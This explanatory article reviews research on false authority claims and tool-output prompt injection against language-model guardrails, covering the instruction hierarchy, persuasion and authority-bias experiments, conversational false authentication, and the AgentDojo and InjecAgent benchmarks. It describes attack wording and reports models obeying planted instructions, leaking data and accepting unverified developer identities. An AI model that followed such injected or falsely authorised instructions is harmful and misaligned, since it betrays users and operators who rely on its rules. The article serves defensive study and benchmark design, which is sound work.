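# False authority claims and tool-output injection against language-model guardrails, and how test sets for them are selected

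## What a false authority claim and a tool injection are

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text in reply to text. Companies that deploy these models give them rules, such as keeping a record private, declining a certain kind of request, or asking before spending money. A guardrail is anything used to keep a model within its rules. It may be a refusal that the developer trained into the model, an instruction in the conversation, or a separate classifier that screens inputs, outputs or tool calls.

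An authority claim is an assertion, without proof the model can check, that the speaker or someone they cite has the right to permit a request. For example, a user might type "I am the administrator" to get a rule set aside. Such claims are hard to handle largely because they may be true, and a real administrator would type the same words.

A tool injection is an instruction that a third party plants in text that a tool returns to the model, such as an email, a file or a web page. It mainly threatens agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email, files or a browser. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps track of its situation over many turns and acts on its surroundings, so a planted instruction can lead it to send an email or delete a file.

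### One stream of text, divided by labels

A language model receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), unlike an email program, which shows the sender's address in a separate field from the message. Application software assembles the conversation as a list of messages, gives each one a role, and writes the list out as that sequence. Special tokens mark where each message begins and which role it has. OpenAI's format guide for its gpt-oss models lists five roles. System and developer messages contain settings and instructions, user messages contain what a person types, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain what a program returned.

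The application always sets the role label on a message, according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). A user can type anything into the body of a message but cannot change its label. A claim to hold a role is part of the body, so anyone who can get text to the model can make one. "The administrator has approved this" is still user text when a user types it, and tool text when a tool retrieves it from a web page.

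Even a correct label records only the channel through which text arrived, not who wrote it. The Model Spec describes the user role as covering input from end users and also serving as a catch-all for other data. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article without noticing the instruction at the bottom.

Experiments suggest that models don't reliably separate a text's role label from what the text claims to be. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only how the label affects the activations. The classifier was then tested on text whose style and label disagreed. Across four models, it scored user-style text under a tool label as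 user text at 76–88% and as tool text at no more than 20%.

Simply claiming that text came from the user also worked. The same researchers hid a fixed command to upload a secret file in web pages and framed it with 212 templates, some of which attributed the text to the user. Those made up 24% of the templates and all of the top 5% when ranked by how strongly the command registered as user text. In 1,000 trials, an agent asked to summarise the page carried out the command 2% of the time where that signal was weakest and 70% where it was strongest. The relation held even among templates that declared the same role, so the wording of the declaration cannot fully explain it. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

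### The instruction hierarchy

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's privileges. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from higher roles override conflicting ones from lower roles. The original version ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

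Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a dataset for training models on this hierarchy, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Going down the roles, let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i would accept. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response lies in both sets;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise.

In words: keep a lower role's constraints only if some response still satisfies everything above them.

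Suppose an assistant works at the front desk of an office building. The system message forbids it to disclose the PIN 4821, and the developer message limits replies to two sentences. A user claims to be the administrator, asks for the PIN, and also asks when the lobby opens. The assistant looks up the hours on a web page, where somebody has added a line saying that the user has approved disclosure and that the assistant should include the PIN.

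1. System: of all possible responses, keep those without the PIN.
2. Developer: plenty of PIN-free responses run to two sentences or fewer, so this constraint stays as well.
3. User: a short reply can give the opening hours and omit the PIN, so the question about the hours stays. No response can both contain and omit the PIN, so that request drops out.
4. Tool: the planted line demands the PIN again and drops out for the same reason. The opening hours on the page remain usable as information.

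That leaves a short reply with the opening hours. The claim to be the administrator had no effect, because the rule ranks labels and that message was labeled "user". The approval on the web page would not have helped even if the user had really given it, since a user cannot waive a system rule.

The formula has a single set for each role, so a strict reader would treat the user's message as one demand for both the hours and the PIN, find no response that satisfies it, and reject the harmless question about the hours along with the request for the PIN. The Model Spec avoids this by filtering each instruction separately.

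A rule with an exception is harder to apply. If the system message allows disclosure only to the administrator, the set C₁ depends on who is typing, and the formula has no step for finding that out. Unless the application checks a login and reports the result in a system message, the model must decide whether the claim is true with little evidence besides the claim itself, and the hierarchy cannot settle the case. Refusing at every mention of a secret does not solve the problem either. Guo and colleagues include items in which the higher-ranking message marks a password as not confidential, and they count a refusal on those items as a failure.

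Another gap is that the rule, read literally, requires the model to follow any instruction in a tool result that doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked one. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to add a certain link to the answer, and no higher-ranked instruction might forbid links. The Model Spec uses a nearly identical case as an example of an instruction to ignore. It gives tool results no authority by default, which is stricter than giving them the lowest rank. Wallace and colleagues were stricter in their training data, where they treated every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use as one to ignore.

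That line is too strict for ordinary work. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's README file, which reaches the model as a tool result. OpenAI therefore allows a higher role to delegate authority to a tool result, explicitly or implicitly, and the model must judge which instructions the user meant it to follow. The term "tool injection" covers only the instructions in a tool result that a third party planted.

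The Model Spec also has a level above system messages, called root, for rules that no message can lift. In its example, a genuine system message announces a "safety testing mode", and the model should disregard the message where it conflicts with a root rule. An authority claim should therefore fail against a root rule whether or not it is true. The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's production models do not yet fully match it. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the common diagnosis is that models have no mechanism for telling instructions from data or for enforcing a ranking among the sources of instructions.

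### How the two attacks differ

| | Authority claim | Tool injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the text | Usually the user | A third party outside the conversation |
| Label it arrives under | User | Tool |
| Who is harmed | The operator of the application, or outsiders | Usually the user |
| Which rule is broken | A lower role may not lift a higher role's rule | Tool results are information and give no orders |

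The row on harm uses Wallace and colleagues' distinction between users attacking an application, for instance to get around a developer's restrictions, and third parties attacking a user, for instance to obtain private data. Some cases don't fit this distinction. An authority claim aimed at a trained refusal may not conflict with any message in the conversation, and it may harm someone the model has never interacted with. A tool injection can harm the company that runs the agent as well as the person using it.

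*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) rates injection through third-party content as potentially much more damaging than injection by the user, because it affects people who are using the application normally. They may be unable to notice the attack. In the earliest demonstrations, the planted text on some pages was invisible to a human reader.

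The attacks also call for different defences. Most tool injections would fail if a model could reliably treat tool results as data. That ability would not stop a user from lying about their authority, because user messages are supposed to contain instructions. The user in the PIN example is allowed to make requests but claims more authority than the label gives them.

Pasted text falls between a false authority claim and a tool injection. An attacker can hide an instruction in a snippet that people copy from a website, and when a user pastes the snippet, the instruction reaches the model under the user label. As in a tool injection, a third party wrote the instruction and the user is the victim, but no tool returned it. It counts as indirect prompt injection, the wider category that includes tool injection. Under the Model Spec, the assistant should ask the user in such cases whether they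 intended the instruction.

### Where they overlap

Anyone who can plant text in a tool result can plant an authority claim there. The line on the web page in the PIN example was both a tool injection, because it arrived in a tool result, and an authority claim, because it said the user had given approval. For it to succeed, the model has to treat data as an instruction and accept a sentence in place of a label.

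Many of the templates that Ye and colleagues tested combined a tool injection with a false authority claim, placing a command inside a web page and falsely stating that it came from the user. Their figures are therefore evidence about this combination, and weaker evidence about users who lie in their own messages. In a related test by Guo and colleagues, called Impersonation, the attacker makes the false claim through a counterfeit label, inserting a fake system message that gives the attacker authority.

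The overlap is harder to guard against when the user has genuinely delegated authority. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to the page to turn off two-factor authentication. The user did give the page authority, but not for that change. The assistant is supposed to stop and ask before changing anything.

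In a survey of 116 papers, Chu traces every attack on the tool layer to one cause, "principal trust inversion", where a principal is a party whose instructions the agent should follow. One person coded all the papers, so this is better read as an interpretation of the literature than as a measurement. A false authority claim delivered through a tool's output fits both categories. Test sets that sort attacks by channel count it as a tool injection, while those that sort by wording count it as an authority claim, and this choice changes the results for both categories.

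### Origins in 2023

Descriptions of both attacks date from the first half of 2023. In February, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection. Greshake and colleagues showed, on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built with GPT-4, that an attacker could leave instructions where a model would later retrieve them. Researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues also argued that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions. In May, *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) classified 78 jailbreak prompts (texts for getting round a model's restrictions) from a public website into ten patterns and three types. One type, "privilege escalation", covered prompts that invoked a superior model, a simulated jailbreak,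 or a "sudo" mode, named after the Unix command that lets a user act as administrator. These prompts are an ancestor of the authority claim but not quite the same thing, since they concern a special state of the model more than the standing of the person writing.

### Items, subsets and attack success rate

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test cases, called items, with a scoring method. Researchers studying one kind of attack often select items from an existing dataset, called the source benchmark, instead of writing new ones. The items they select by a stated rule form a subset.

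In their 2023 classification, Liu and colleagues combined 78 prompts with 40 forbidden questions to make 3,120 items. Fourteen of the prompts (17.96%) used privilege escalation, so a subset of that type would hold 560 items. But a prompt could belong to several types, and 76 of the 78 (97.44%) counted as "pretending", for instance by setting up a role-play, so at least 12 of the 14 did both. Liu and colleagues report that privilege-escalation prompts combining several techniques were more likely to succeed, but a subset like this one cannot be used to measure how much of that success came from the claim to privilege.

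The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Its value depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Guo and colleagues paid people to attack GPT-5-Mini and to keep revising their attacks. The attackers made about 33 attempts per task and succeeded on 36.2% of the 271 tasks, but in only 1.5% of individual attempts.

Studies also differ in what they count as success. Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent uploaded the file, while Liu and colleagues read the responses and judged whether each one broke the rules. The measure covers only attacks, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score of zero. Its counterpart is the false alarm rate, the share of legitimate items that a guardrail blocks.

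## Controlled experiments on false authority in prompts

Claims to authority often come with role-play, as in Liu and colleagues' collection. Controlled experiments can separate the effects of the two by comparing an attack with a matched control, a prompt that is identical except for the feature under study. If a model helps a stranger with 25 of 100 requests and a famous expert with 35, and nothing else differs between the prompts, the expert's standing accounts for the extra ten.

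Researchers have measured three outcomes in this way, which are easy to confuse. A model may break a rule it would otherwise have kept, accept a statement as true because the prompt attributes it to an expert, or accept that the user is who they claim to be. None of these implies the others. For example, the front-desk assistant described earlier could accept that a user is the administrator and still withhold the PIN.

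### Authority and rule-breaking

*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, which tested seven persuasion techniques from social psychology on requests for help with making regulated drugs. The techniques included authority, commitment (getting the model to agree to a smaller request first) and unity (appealing to a shared identity). The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning switched on. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations of three models, six substances, seven techniques and two prompt versions, or 126,000 in all. Another language model graded the responses as no, partial or full compliance, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters.

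Across all seven techniques, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3%. The authority technique had a smaller effect, raising compliance from 25% to 35%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a technique, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant.

However, the authority in the published example is a prestigious character in a story, not a claim of permission. The prompt casts the model as a chemistry student who sees Marie Curie and an unknown woman nearby. In the control, the stranger asks how to make the substance, and in the test version, Curie asks. This is a careful control because Curie's name appears in both prompts. But the user does not claim to be Curie, and nobody in the scene says the model is allowed to answer. The result shows that a prestigious character raises compliance, but the example does not test a user typing "I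 am the administrator".

The unity test makes it doubtful that Curie's standing caused the higher compliance. Its example uses almost the same scene with the student's sister making the request, and compliance rose from 23% to 45%, though a sister has no more right than a stranger to lift a rule. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the techniques by these figures, because the effects depended heavily on wording. The controls support that warning, since one technique's control prompts drew 57% compliance, 32 points more than the authority controls, with the same models and substances. The choice of innocuous setting therefore changed compliance about three times as much as the famous name did.

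The choice of substances also limits how far the ten-point effect generalises. After a pilot run, the researchers drew one substance per drug category from those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This leaves room for an effect to appear, but it may be much smaller for requests that models almost always refuse.

Real attackers can also try again. If attempts were independent and each had the average chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 76% of the time without the authority cue and 88% of the time with it. These figures are only illustrative because requests vary in difficulty, but they suggest that retrying can help an attacker more than the cue does when a model's refusals are already unreliable.

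The team's earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. Persuasion raised compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% over 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, an older model without a reasoning step. When the user asked the model to insult them, an appeal to authority raised compliance from 32% to 72%. The user said that a world-famous AI developer had assured them the model would help, while in the control the assurance came from a man with no knowledge of AI. This comes closer to an authority claim, since the user cites someone who might plausibly have a say over the model. The control is less neutral, though, because it explicitly describes the man as ignorant.

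Meincke and colleagues attribute the smaller overall effect in 2026 to more resistant models and a more serious request. The authority cue also changed, so the drop from 40 to 10 points does not measure progress in resisting authority claims.

In *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, Buskila (2026) tested prompts that report what the user's doctor said, which an ordinary user might type without meaning any harm. MedGemma-4B is a small open medical model whose documentation rules out giving specific doses, definitive diagnoses and advice to skip emergency care, among other things. Buskila asked the model 250 questions that invited such answers, each in six versions, and ran every version three times.

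The plain questions drew a prohibited answer 29.0% of the time. When the user added that a doctor had already given them (unsafe) advice and asked whether the model agreed, the rate rose to 43.7%. When the question was presented as part of a medical exam, it rose to 53.1%. With two blunt commands to override the model's caution, the rates were 32.7% and 32.1%, and neither differed significantly from the rate for the plain questions in paired tests. A filter that looks for override commands would therefore miss the doctor and exam versions, which raised the rate most.

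The effect of the doctor's supposed advice varied by topic. On questions about combining two drugs, it lowered the rate from 87.3% to 50.7%. The model gave a verdict on nearly all of these questions when they were asked plainly, and asking whether it agreed seems to have prompted it to object. On the other four topics together, the rate rose from about 14% to 42%. The version with the doctor's advice was also the only one that raised the rate for emergencies, from 2.0% to 25.3%.

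These are large effects, but the control is not matched. The doctor version also adds an unsafe recommendation and asks the model to endorse it, and the model might have endorsed the same advice from a neighbour. The result also depends on the grader. Buskila's three automatic judges all gave the same label to only 36.1% of responses. The main judge was a language model, while a simpler judge that searched for text patterns gave the doctor version a lower rate than the plain questions (7.5% against 12.9%).

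None of these experiments includes a case where the cited authority had actually given permission, so they cannot measure false alarms. SudoBench, a benchmark of paired cases, addresses this by including some cases where the claimed permission is real.

### Deference to experts on questions of fact

Some experiments use no rules and measure whether a model gives up a correct answer when an authority endorses a wrong one. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine saying that a person of a given rank thought a particular option was correct. They used four ranks in each field and tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters.

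Their clearest case is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly without a hint. The table shows how its accuracy changed when the person named in the prompt endorsed a wrong answer.

| Person endorsing the wrong answer | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| First-year medical student | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 |
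| Chief medical resident | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 |

The rows differ only in the title, so this study isolates the effect of rank more cleanly than the others. Most of the damage occurred with the highest title. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong.

Qwen-2.5-14B, however, answered more mathematics questions correctly with a wrong hint than with no hint. Its accuracy rose by 18.5 points when the hint was attributed to a high-school student and by 11.4 points when it was attributed to a professor. Accuracy was still lower with the professor's hint than with the student's, but adding any line to the prompt evidently changed how the model answered.

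Mammen and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models are about as susceptible as other models. They read each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to the option letters, without having it write anything first, so the reasoning models could not reason before answering. Some of them scored close to chance when the prompt contained no hint. The conclusion may not hold for the same models in normal use.

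Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, had models answer trivia questions in their own words, which is closer to ordinary use. They added a short note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source, and counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without it. In seven of eight models, the note flipped 45–88% of those answers, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Grok-4.20 at the high end. The exception, Gemini-3.1-Pro, switched to the wrong answer only 0.6% of the time, so a capable model need not be susceptible to this cue.

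In four of the eight models, a user who claimed to be an expert had far less influence than the verified source. In three others the gap was much smaller, and Gemini-3.1-Pro followed neither. In GPT-5.4, one of the four, the verified-source note raised the share of wrong answers by 34.5 points, while the user's claim lowered it by 3.1. In Grok-4.20, the note raised it by 79.6 points and the user's claim by 0.8. This suggests that training a model not to follow users' false claims does not stop it from following false claims from sources. However, the comparison is not perfectly matched, because the user was only "pretty sure", and Kumar and Chopra found that tentative notes from a source changed fewer answers than confident ones.

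A trivia question involves no rule, and trusting a source described as verified is often sensible. The finding matters for attacks because anyone who can edit a web page can describe its contents as verified. The instruction hierarchy offers little protection, since a false statement is not an instruction. For example, if the front-desk assistant retrieved a page stating that the current user was the verified administrator, the hierarchy would not apply because the page gives no order. Kumar and Chopra did not test live tools, so their results do not show what an agent would do after accepting such a statement.

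### Rank in the text against rank in the label

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of stating rank in ordinary words with the effect of the role labels on messages. Models received everyday writing tasks with two harmless but incompatible instructions, such as writing at least ten sentences and writing fewer than five. In one condition, the system message contained the instruction that should prevail and the user message contained the other. In the social conditions, a single user message contained both instructions and attributed them to contrasting sources, such as a CEO and an intern. The table shows how often a response satisfied only the instruction that should prevail.

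| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | *Nature* paper over personal blog | Majority over minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Every social framing scored higher than the system label, and Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more reliably to familiar social ranks than to message roles. The figures support a weaker conclusion, since they are better evidence that the system label was weak than that the CEO framing was strong. A model that ignored rank would still follow the CEO in about half of the responses that satisfied exactly one instruction, so only a rate above 50% shows by itself that the higher rank prevailed. For the CEO and the *Nature* paper, only GPT-4o mini exceeded 50%. Claude's 53.2% for the majority is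 an average of 75.6% with the instructions in one order and 30.8% in the other, so their order mattered a great deal.

In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the test to two Llama 3.1 models. With short prompts, both models followed the CEO's instruction about 42% of the time. With longer and more detailed prompts, the smaller model followed it 50.6% of the time and the larger 60.8%. The models followed the system message in at most 18% of comparable conflicts. All of these models date from 2024, and current ones may follow the labels better.

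Neither study tested a claim of CEO authority in the user message against a conflicting system message, which a false authority claim usually has to override. The studies also didn't test a guardrail, since a user is entitled to ask for five sentences or ten. Both used only plain statements of rank, without counterfeit labels like those in the Impersonation test.

### Why authority cues work

Meincke and colleagues say they do not know exactly why persuasion works on language models, but they offer a plausible explanation. Human writing contains many exchanges in which people defer to experts, and a model trained on that writing learns the pattern. Developers then train the model on human ratings, which tend to reward polite and cooperative replies, and this may reinforce the deference. Geng and colleagues also point to the original training text, where social ranks appear throughout, whereas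 models learn the difference between system and user messages mainly in later training.

Evidence from models' internal activations fits this account. Mammen and colleagues generated correct answers in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without giving anyone a title. They computed the average difference between a model's activations for the two styles. When they subtracted that difference while the model answered exam questions, a physician's wrong hint misled it less. This suggests that the model represents both writing style and titles as signs of expertise.

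Kumar and Chopra used a related method to test whether deferring to a source and agreeing with a user are the same thing inside a model. The activations at a given point in the network form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a vector h. An authority cue shifts this vector, on average, in some direction v, scaled here to length one. To remove the component in that direction, they replaced h with

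h′ = h − (h · v)v

They did this separately with a direction fitted to the verified-source note and one fitted to the user's claim of expertise. The table shows how much agreement with the wrong answer changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Change when a source endorses the answer | Change when the user endorses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
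| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction mainly affected the model's response to the corresponding cue. The effects were less separate in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing a direction associated with the general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra excluded that model from their causal claim.

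The source and user directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each direction encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and that a small remainder encodes who. They present this as an interpretation because they did not isolate the shared part.

Removing a more general authority direction reduced agreement with wrong sources in four of five open models. On trivia questions, agreement fell most in Qwen3.5, from 42.7% to 5.2%. Accuracy on two standard tests did not detectably fall, but the samples were too small to rule out a drop of several points. Kumar and Chopra did not check whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, and they do not propose the method as a defence against prompt injection.

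The missing check matters because deferring to experts is often right. In Mammen and colleagues' tests, a correct hint from a physician raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 38.1 points, slightly more than a wrong one lowered it. Part of the authority effect may be reasonable inference from a false premise, and a model that ignored expert opinion to avoid errors from wrong hints would also lose the accuracy gained from correct ones.

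*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) proposes instead that models respond mainly to explicit instructions about precedence and much less to social signals. In its pilot study, descriptions of credentials and expertise produced a 6% asymmetry, which could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The asymmetry was 35% in the full experiment, where prompts assigned hierarchical roles and stated whose judgment took precedence. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Mammen and colleagues' results, where a job title was enough, but the tasks differed, and a model may well respond to both titles and statements of precedence. An attacker can include both in the same false claim.

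It is also unclear how much reasoning helps models resist persuasion. Meincke and colleagues report that the models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt in their written reasoning, yet compliance still rose on average. They infer that the susceptibility lies below the level of explicit reasoning. But all three models in the main study had reasoning switched on, and the comparison without it comes from a different, older model. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would be a better test.

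### Believing an identity and granting a privilege

The experiments above rarely required the model to judge who was typing. Abbas and Xu (2026) studied that judgment directly in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*. They told ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Mistral and Llama that the user was one of the model's developers, and none of the five accepted the claim on its own. They then asked each model to write a test to distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user. When a model agreed, they answered its questions with detailed technical explanations based partly on public documentation.

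The models now diverged. Claude refused to set a test because it could not check the answers. ChatGPT asked questions but maintained that the answers could show knowledge but not establish identity. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions, graded the answers and declared the user verified. Llama also accepted the user as its developer, in less formal terms. None of these conversations included a login, employee record or signed credential. The three models that accepted the claim had chosen the questions, set the grading criteria and graded the answers themselves, so they based their verdicts entirely on what the user wrote.

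Abbas and Xu call this *conversational false authentication*. In their notation, Auth_ext(U, R) = 1 when a trusted system outside the model has established that user U holds role R, and Auth_M(U, R) = 1 when the model's output treats U as holding R. False authentication occurs when Auth_M(U, R) = 1 but Auth_ext(U, R) = 0.

In these tests, users gained no new privileges when a model accepted their claimed identity. When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether verified status changed what the user could see or do, both answered that it did not. Llama claimed that it could see details of its own configuration, some of which did not match the computer it was running on, but it refused requests for server names, API keys and other secrets. The evidence is stronger for Llama because the researchers tested it with actual requests. Qwen and Mistral only described what they would do, and a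 model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong.

A benchmark would record three failures here if it scored acceptance of the identity, but none if it scored disclosure of secrets. Abbas and Xu report one outcome per model and no failure rates, so their experiment shows that the failure can happen but not how often. An attacker would also go on to ask for something that a real developer could obtain, and would probably keep asking.

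The false verdict becomes more dangerous if an application stores it. An agent might summarise a long conversation and record that the user is a verified developer. A later step could then treat that line as fact, although the model was its only source. Abbas and Xu's tests involved no tools, so they did not observe this. To prevent it, they recommend that an application record who issued each role and when it expires, in fields that generated text cannot change. They also recommend that the application use that record, rather than the model's judgment, to authorise sensitive tools.

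## Simulated tool environments and what they measure

Most of the experiments on authority recorded what a model wrote, which is weak evidence about what an agent would do with someone's inbox or bank account. To test that safely, researchers connect an agent to simulated tools filled with invented data and plant an instruction in one tool's output. A program then checks what the agent changed.

### How AgentDojo works

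Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built the simulation that many later studies use. Its four environments are a Slack chat, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each test case has four parts.

1. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel.
2. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account.
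3. A slot is a placeholder in the environment's data, for example in the body of an email, where the attack text goes. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, and the framework uses that list to pick slots in results the agent will need to read.
4. Two checking functions run after the agent stops. One decides whether the agent completed the user's task, based on its answer and on what changed in the environment. The other decides whether the attacker's goal came true.

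The checks are ordinary code. A language model judge would also have to read the planted text, and an attack that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

Within each environment, AgentDojo pairs every user task with every attacker's goal.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
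| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases repeat only 27 goals. Each Workspace goal appears in 40 cases, so a model that learns to refuse one such goal can lower its overall attack success rate by up to six percentage points.

The set has also grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations. Some of the additions are Workspace goals that involve stealing data in bulk, which came from *AgentDojo Inspect*, a version in the US government's data catalogue. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, and some later papers use only part of the set.

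### One case from request to score

The following case pairs one of AgentDojo's user tasks with an invented, harmless goal.

1. The user asks how many appointments they have on May 15, 2024, and wants a summary of the descriptions. Suppose the calendar holds three.
2. The framework fills a slot in one appointment's description with text asking the agent to add an event called "Cake" at noon the next day.
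3. The agent calls the calendar tool. The three appointments come back under the tool label, and one of them contains the planted text.
4. The agent may or may not create the event. It then answers the user.
5. One function checks the answer, and the other looks for "Cake" in the calendar.

| What the agent does | User's task | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports three appointments and adds nothing | Completed | Failed |
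| Reports three appointments and adds "Cake" | Not completed cleanly | Succeeded |
| Stops without answering and adds nothing | Not completed | Failed |
| Adds "Cake" and never answers | Not completed | Succeeded |

The attack success rate is the average of the last column over all cases. The average of the middle column is "utility under attack", the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects from the attack. AgentDojo also runs the user tasks with no attack and calls the share completed "benign utility".

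The agent in the third row gets a perfect security score because it breaks down, and a model that refuses everything would get the same score. An agent may also fall for the attack but fail to complete the attacker's task. Command R+, a model from the first round of tests, had an attack success rate of 0.95%, but it completed only 25.4% of the user tasks even without an attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to achieve the attacker's goal.

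An attack also counts as successful only if the agent completes every part of the attacker's goal. One travel goal requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o never did both, though it often did one. The user's data could therefore leak even in a case scored as a failed attack.

### Who the attack claims to be

AgentDojo's standard attack text is written as a message from the user. It addresses the model by name, gives the user's name as the sender, and asks the model to do the attacker's task before the original one. Like many of Ye and colleagues' templates, it is both a tool injection and a false authority claim. *PI-Hunter* (2026) also uses a version written as a system message, which claims a higher rank than the user's.

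In 2024, the standard text, which claims to come from the user, succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Three other wordings without that claim succeeded in 3.7% to 5.7%. These results don't isolate the effect of the claim, because the wordings differ in other ways, such as the standard text's greater length and politeness and its statement that the model can finish the original task afterwards.

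A closer comparison changed only the names.

| Names in the planted message | Attack success rate against GPT-4o |
| --- | --- |
| None ("the model", "the user") | 45.8% |
| Correct user and correct model | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Using correct names in the injected message barely raised the attack's success rate, while using a wrong one halved it. The system message in these tests gave the user's real name, so GPT-4o could notice that the supposed sender's name did not match. But addressing the model by the wrong name lowered the rate just as much, and the model's name has no bearing on the sender's authority. Any mismatch may simply have made the message look suspicious. Every version claimed to come from the user, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that claim.

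The attacker's control over the page also affected the results. Planted text succeeded most often near the end of a tool's output, up to 70% of the time. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the tools returned, the success rate reached 92%. All these figures come from models that developers have since replaced several times.

### InjecAgent's fixed responses

In AgentDojo, the agent has to reach the planted text through its own tool calls. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) skips that step by starting after the agent has supposedly called the right tool and supplying a prewritten response. In one case, a user asks whether a dentist has good reviews. The tool response contains a single review, whose text is an instruction to book an appointment. The attack succeeds if the agent's next action is to call the booking tool.

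The benchmark combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions, for 1,054 cases. It divides the instructions into two types of harm:

- Thirty cause direct harm with a single tool call, for example by making a payment or unlocking a door.
- Thirty-two steal data, which takes two calls. The agent must first fetch something private and then email it to the attacker. GPT-4 invents the private data that the first call returns.

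An agent built on GPT-4 carried out 14.7% of the direct-harm attacks and 31.9% of the data-theft attacks. It fetched the data in 32.7% of the theft cases, and once it had done so, it sent the data on 97.7% of the time. Nearly all of its resistance to theft came at the fetching step, which is awkward to refuse because an agent should normally fetch a user's own records.

Fixed responses take little compute and give every model the same text, but they cannot show whether the agent would have finished the user's task. Zhan and colleagues also leave malformed outputs out of their main success rate, so each model's score covers a somewhat different set of cases.

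InjecAgent's injections contain fewer explicit statements about who is speaking than AgentDojo's standard text, but four of the six sample instructions in the paper's list of categories refer to "my" door, records or accounts, as though the user had written them. A researcher who wanted injections without any authority claim would have to remove such cases.

### Separating authority from the rest of an injection

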